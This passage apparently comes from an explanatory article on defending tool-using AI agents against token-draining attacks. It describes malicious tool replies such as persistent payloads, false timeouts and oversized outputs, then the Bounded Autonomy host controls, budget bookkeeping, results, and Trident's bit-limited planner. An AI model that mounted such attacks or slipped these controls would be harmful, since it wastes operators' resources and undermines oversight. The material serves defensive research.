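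Such controls aren't yet routine. Zhang and colleagues' work on repeated charges for old tool replies led them to examine existing agent software, where they found that safeguards visible in the code were uncommon. They reported the problem to the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol's Python SDK, who closed the report and said the host application was responsible for limiting what goes back into the model.

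### Bounded Autonomy

Chen and colleagues combined a frozen task graph with a strict token account in a design called Bounded Autonomy. A trusted program, the Host, loads a graph of subtasks, their order and the tools each may use. The agent can plan freely within a subtask, but it can't add subtasks or change their order. For the refund agent, the subtasks could be "find the customer's ID" and "issue the refund". A look-up tool that calls for fifty more steps can waste tokens within the first subtask, but it can't create new subtasks with their own budgets.

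The Host also decides when a subtask is complete by checking the business's own records, so neither the agent nor a tool can end a subtask by reporting success. Once a subtask is complete, the Host replaces the conversation with a short summary built from fixed fields, so padding doesn't carry over to the next subtask.

The Host gives each subtask a token budget once. It bases the budget on ordinary training runs and the size of the first request, then adds a 2% margin. Retrying or replanning doesn't renew the budget. When the budget runs out or the Host detects a loop, the agent may draw on a recovery pool, which holds 10% of the run's total allowance. All subtasks share this pool, nothing refills it, and a run can make at most three recovery attempts.

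The limit on total tokens follows from simple bookkeeping. Let H be the run's allowance, S the tokens already used, P the tokens reserved for calls in progress and A the tokens still available. At every moment,

$$H=S+P+A.$$

Before each call to the model, the Host computes q, the most tokens the call could use, from the length of the input and the maximum length of the answer. It moves q from A to P and starts the call only if the relevant account holds at least q. After the call, it moves the tokens actually used, which are at most q, from P to S and returns the rest to A. None of the three amounts can become negative, so S never exceeds H.

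This proof holds however the agent plans and whatever the attacker writes, provided that the token counts are correct, every call goes through the Host and the attacker can't alter the Host's records. The attacker can still use up the allowance, and then the task may fail.

The table gives the results with Qwen3.8-Flash for each attack at its strongest. The undefended agent had the same guidance and limits, so the differences come from the Host's enforcement and recovery.

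| Attack | Tokens per task with the defence | Cost inflation factor | Task success, compared with no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 179,800 | 1 | 76% for both |
| Four persistent payloads | 212,800 | 1.2 | 43%, down from 57% |
| Four false timeouts | 207,200 | 1.2 | 48%, up from 43% |
| One oversized reply | about 211,000 | 1.2 | 3 points lower |

The defence works best against oversized replies. Across the four sizes tested, the defended agent used between 201,400 and 219,300 tokens, while the undefended agent reached 912,800. The defence added almost no tokens to the normal workload.

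Against persistent payloads, much of the saving comes from tasks the agent didn't finish. At the highest strength, the agent used about 495,000 tokens per completed task with the defence and 482,000 without it, so the defence saves nothing by that measure. Against timeouts, the defence reduced tokens per completed task from 508,000 to 432,000. An attacker who wants the task to fail may benefit from a tight budget.

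The recovery pool prevents a much larger loss. Removing it and leaving only the one-time budgets lowered average success across all attack strengths from 58% to 21% under persistent payloads, from 64% to 23% under oversized replies and from 55% to 31% under timeouts. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the defence also reduced token use under all three attacks, but it lowered success under the strongest payloads and the strongest timeouts. Chen and colleagues used the same fixed attacks with and without the defence, so these results don't cover an attacker who designs replies to drain particular budgets.

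### What a fixed plan gives up

A fixed plan can fail without any attacker. *DynaDrive-Bench* (2026) tests agents that plan a day of driving and appointments in a changing city. A plan computed in advance from forecasts passed every check before execution for all 144 days. When carried out, it completed 78.5% of the days and only 38% of the 50 hard ones, which implies that it completed every calm day. On the calm days it also scored higher than seven of the eight language-model agents. Its inflexibility therefore did severe harm only when conditions changed.

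Some agents also replan so badly that a fixed plan helps them. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) tested web agents on 158 hard tasks and found that fixed plans gave more consistent results than plans that a single agent revised as it went. The agents that revised their plans often repeated actions, lost track of their progress or marked subtasks as complete too early.

Other tasks can't be fully planned in advance. *Trident* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to do whatever a caterer's email requests. A plan made before reading the email would block a fraudulent payment, but it would also leave out the legitimate requests. Trident's planner never reads the email. It sends questions to a separate model that does, and it may see only answers from a fixed list, such as yes or no. A trusted program counts the bits of information in these answers against a budget β, and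 counts other signals an attacker could trigger, such as failed queries, against a second budget σ.

If the trusted inputs and the models' random choices are fixed, the attacker can select among at most 2^(β+σ) courses of action. This bound holds whatever the models do, and a version of the proof in Lean confirms it. On 45 tasks whose plans depend on what the agent reads, Trident completed 54% to 74% under attack, depending on the model, and did better on average than the other defences tested.

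The refund agent's planner receives six yes-or-no answers about which tools work, which is six bits. If it receives no other signals, the attacker can choose among at most 64 courses of action, and a defender could compute the cost of each one. With thirty bits there could be more than a billion, and finding the worst becomes a serious search problem again.
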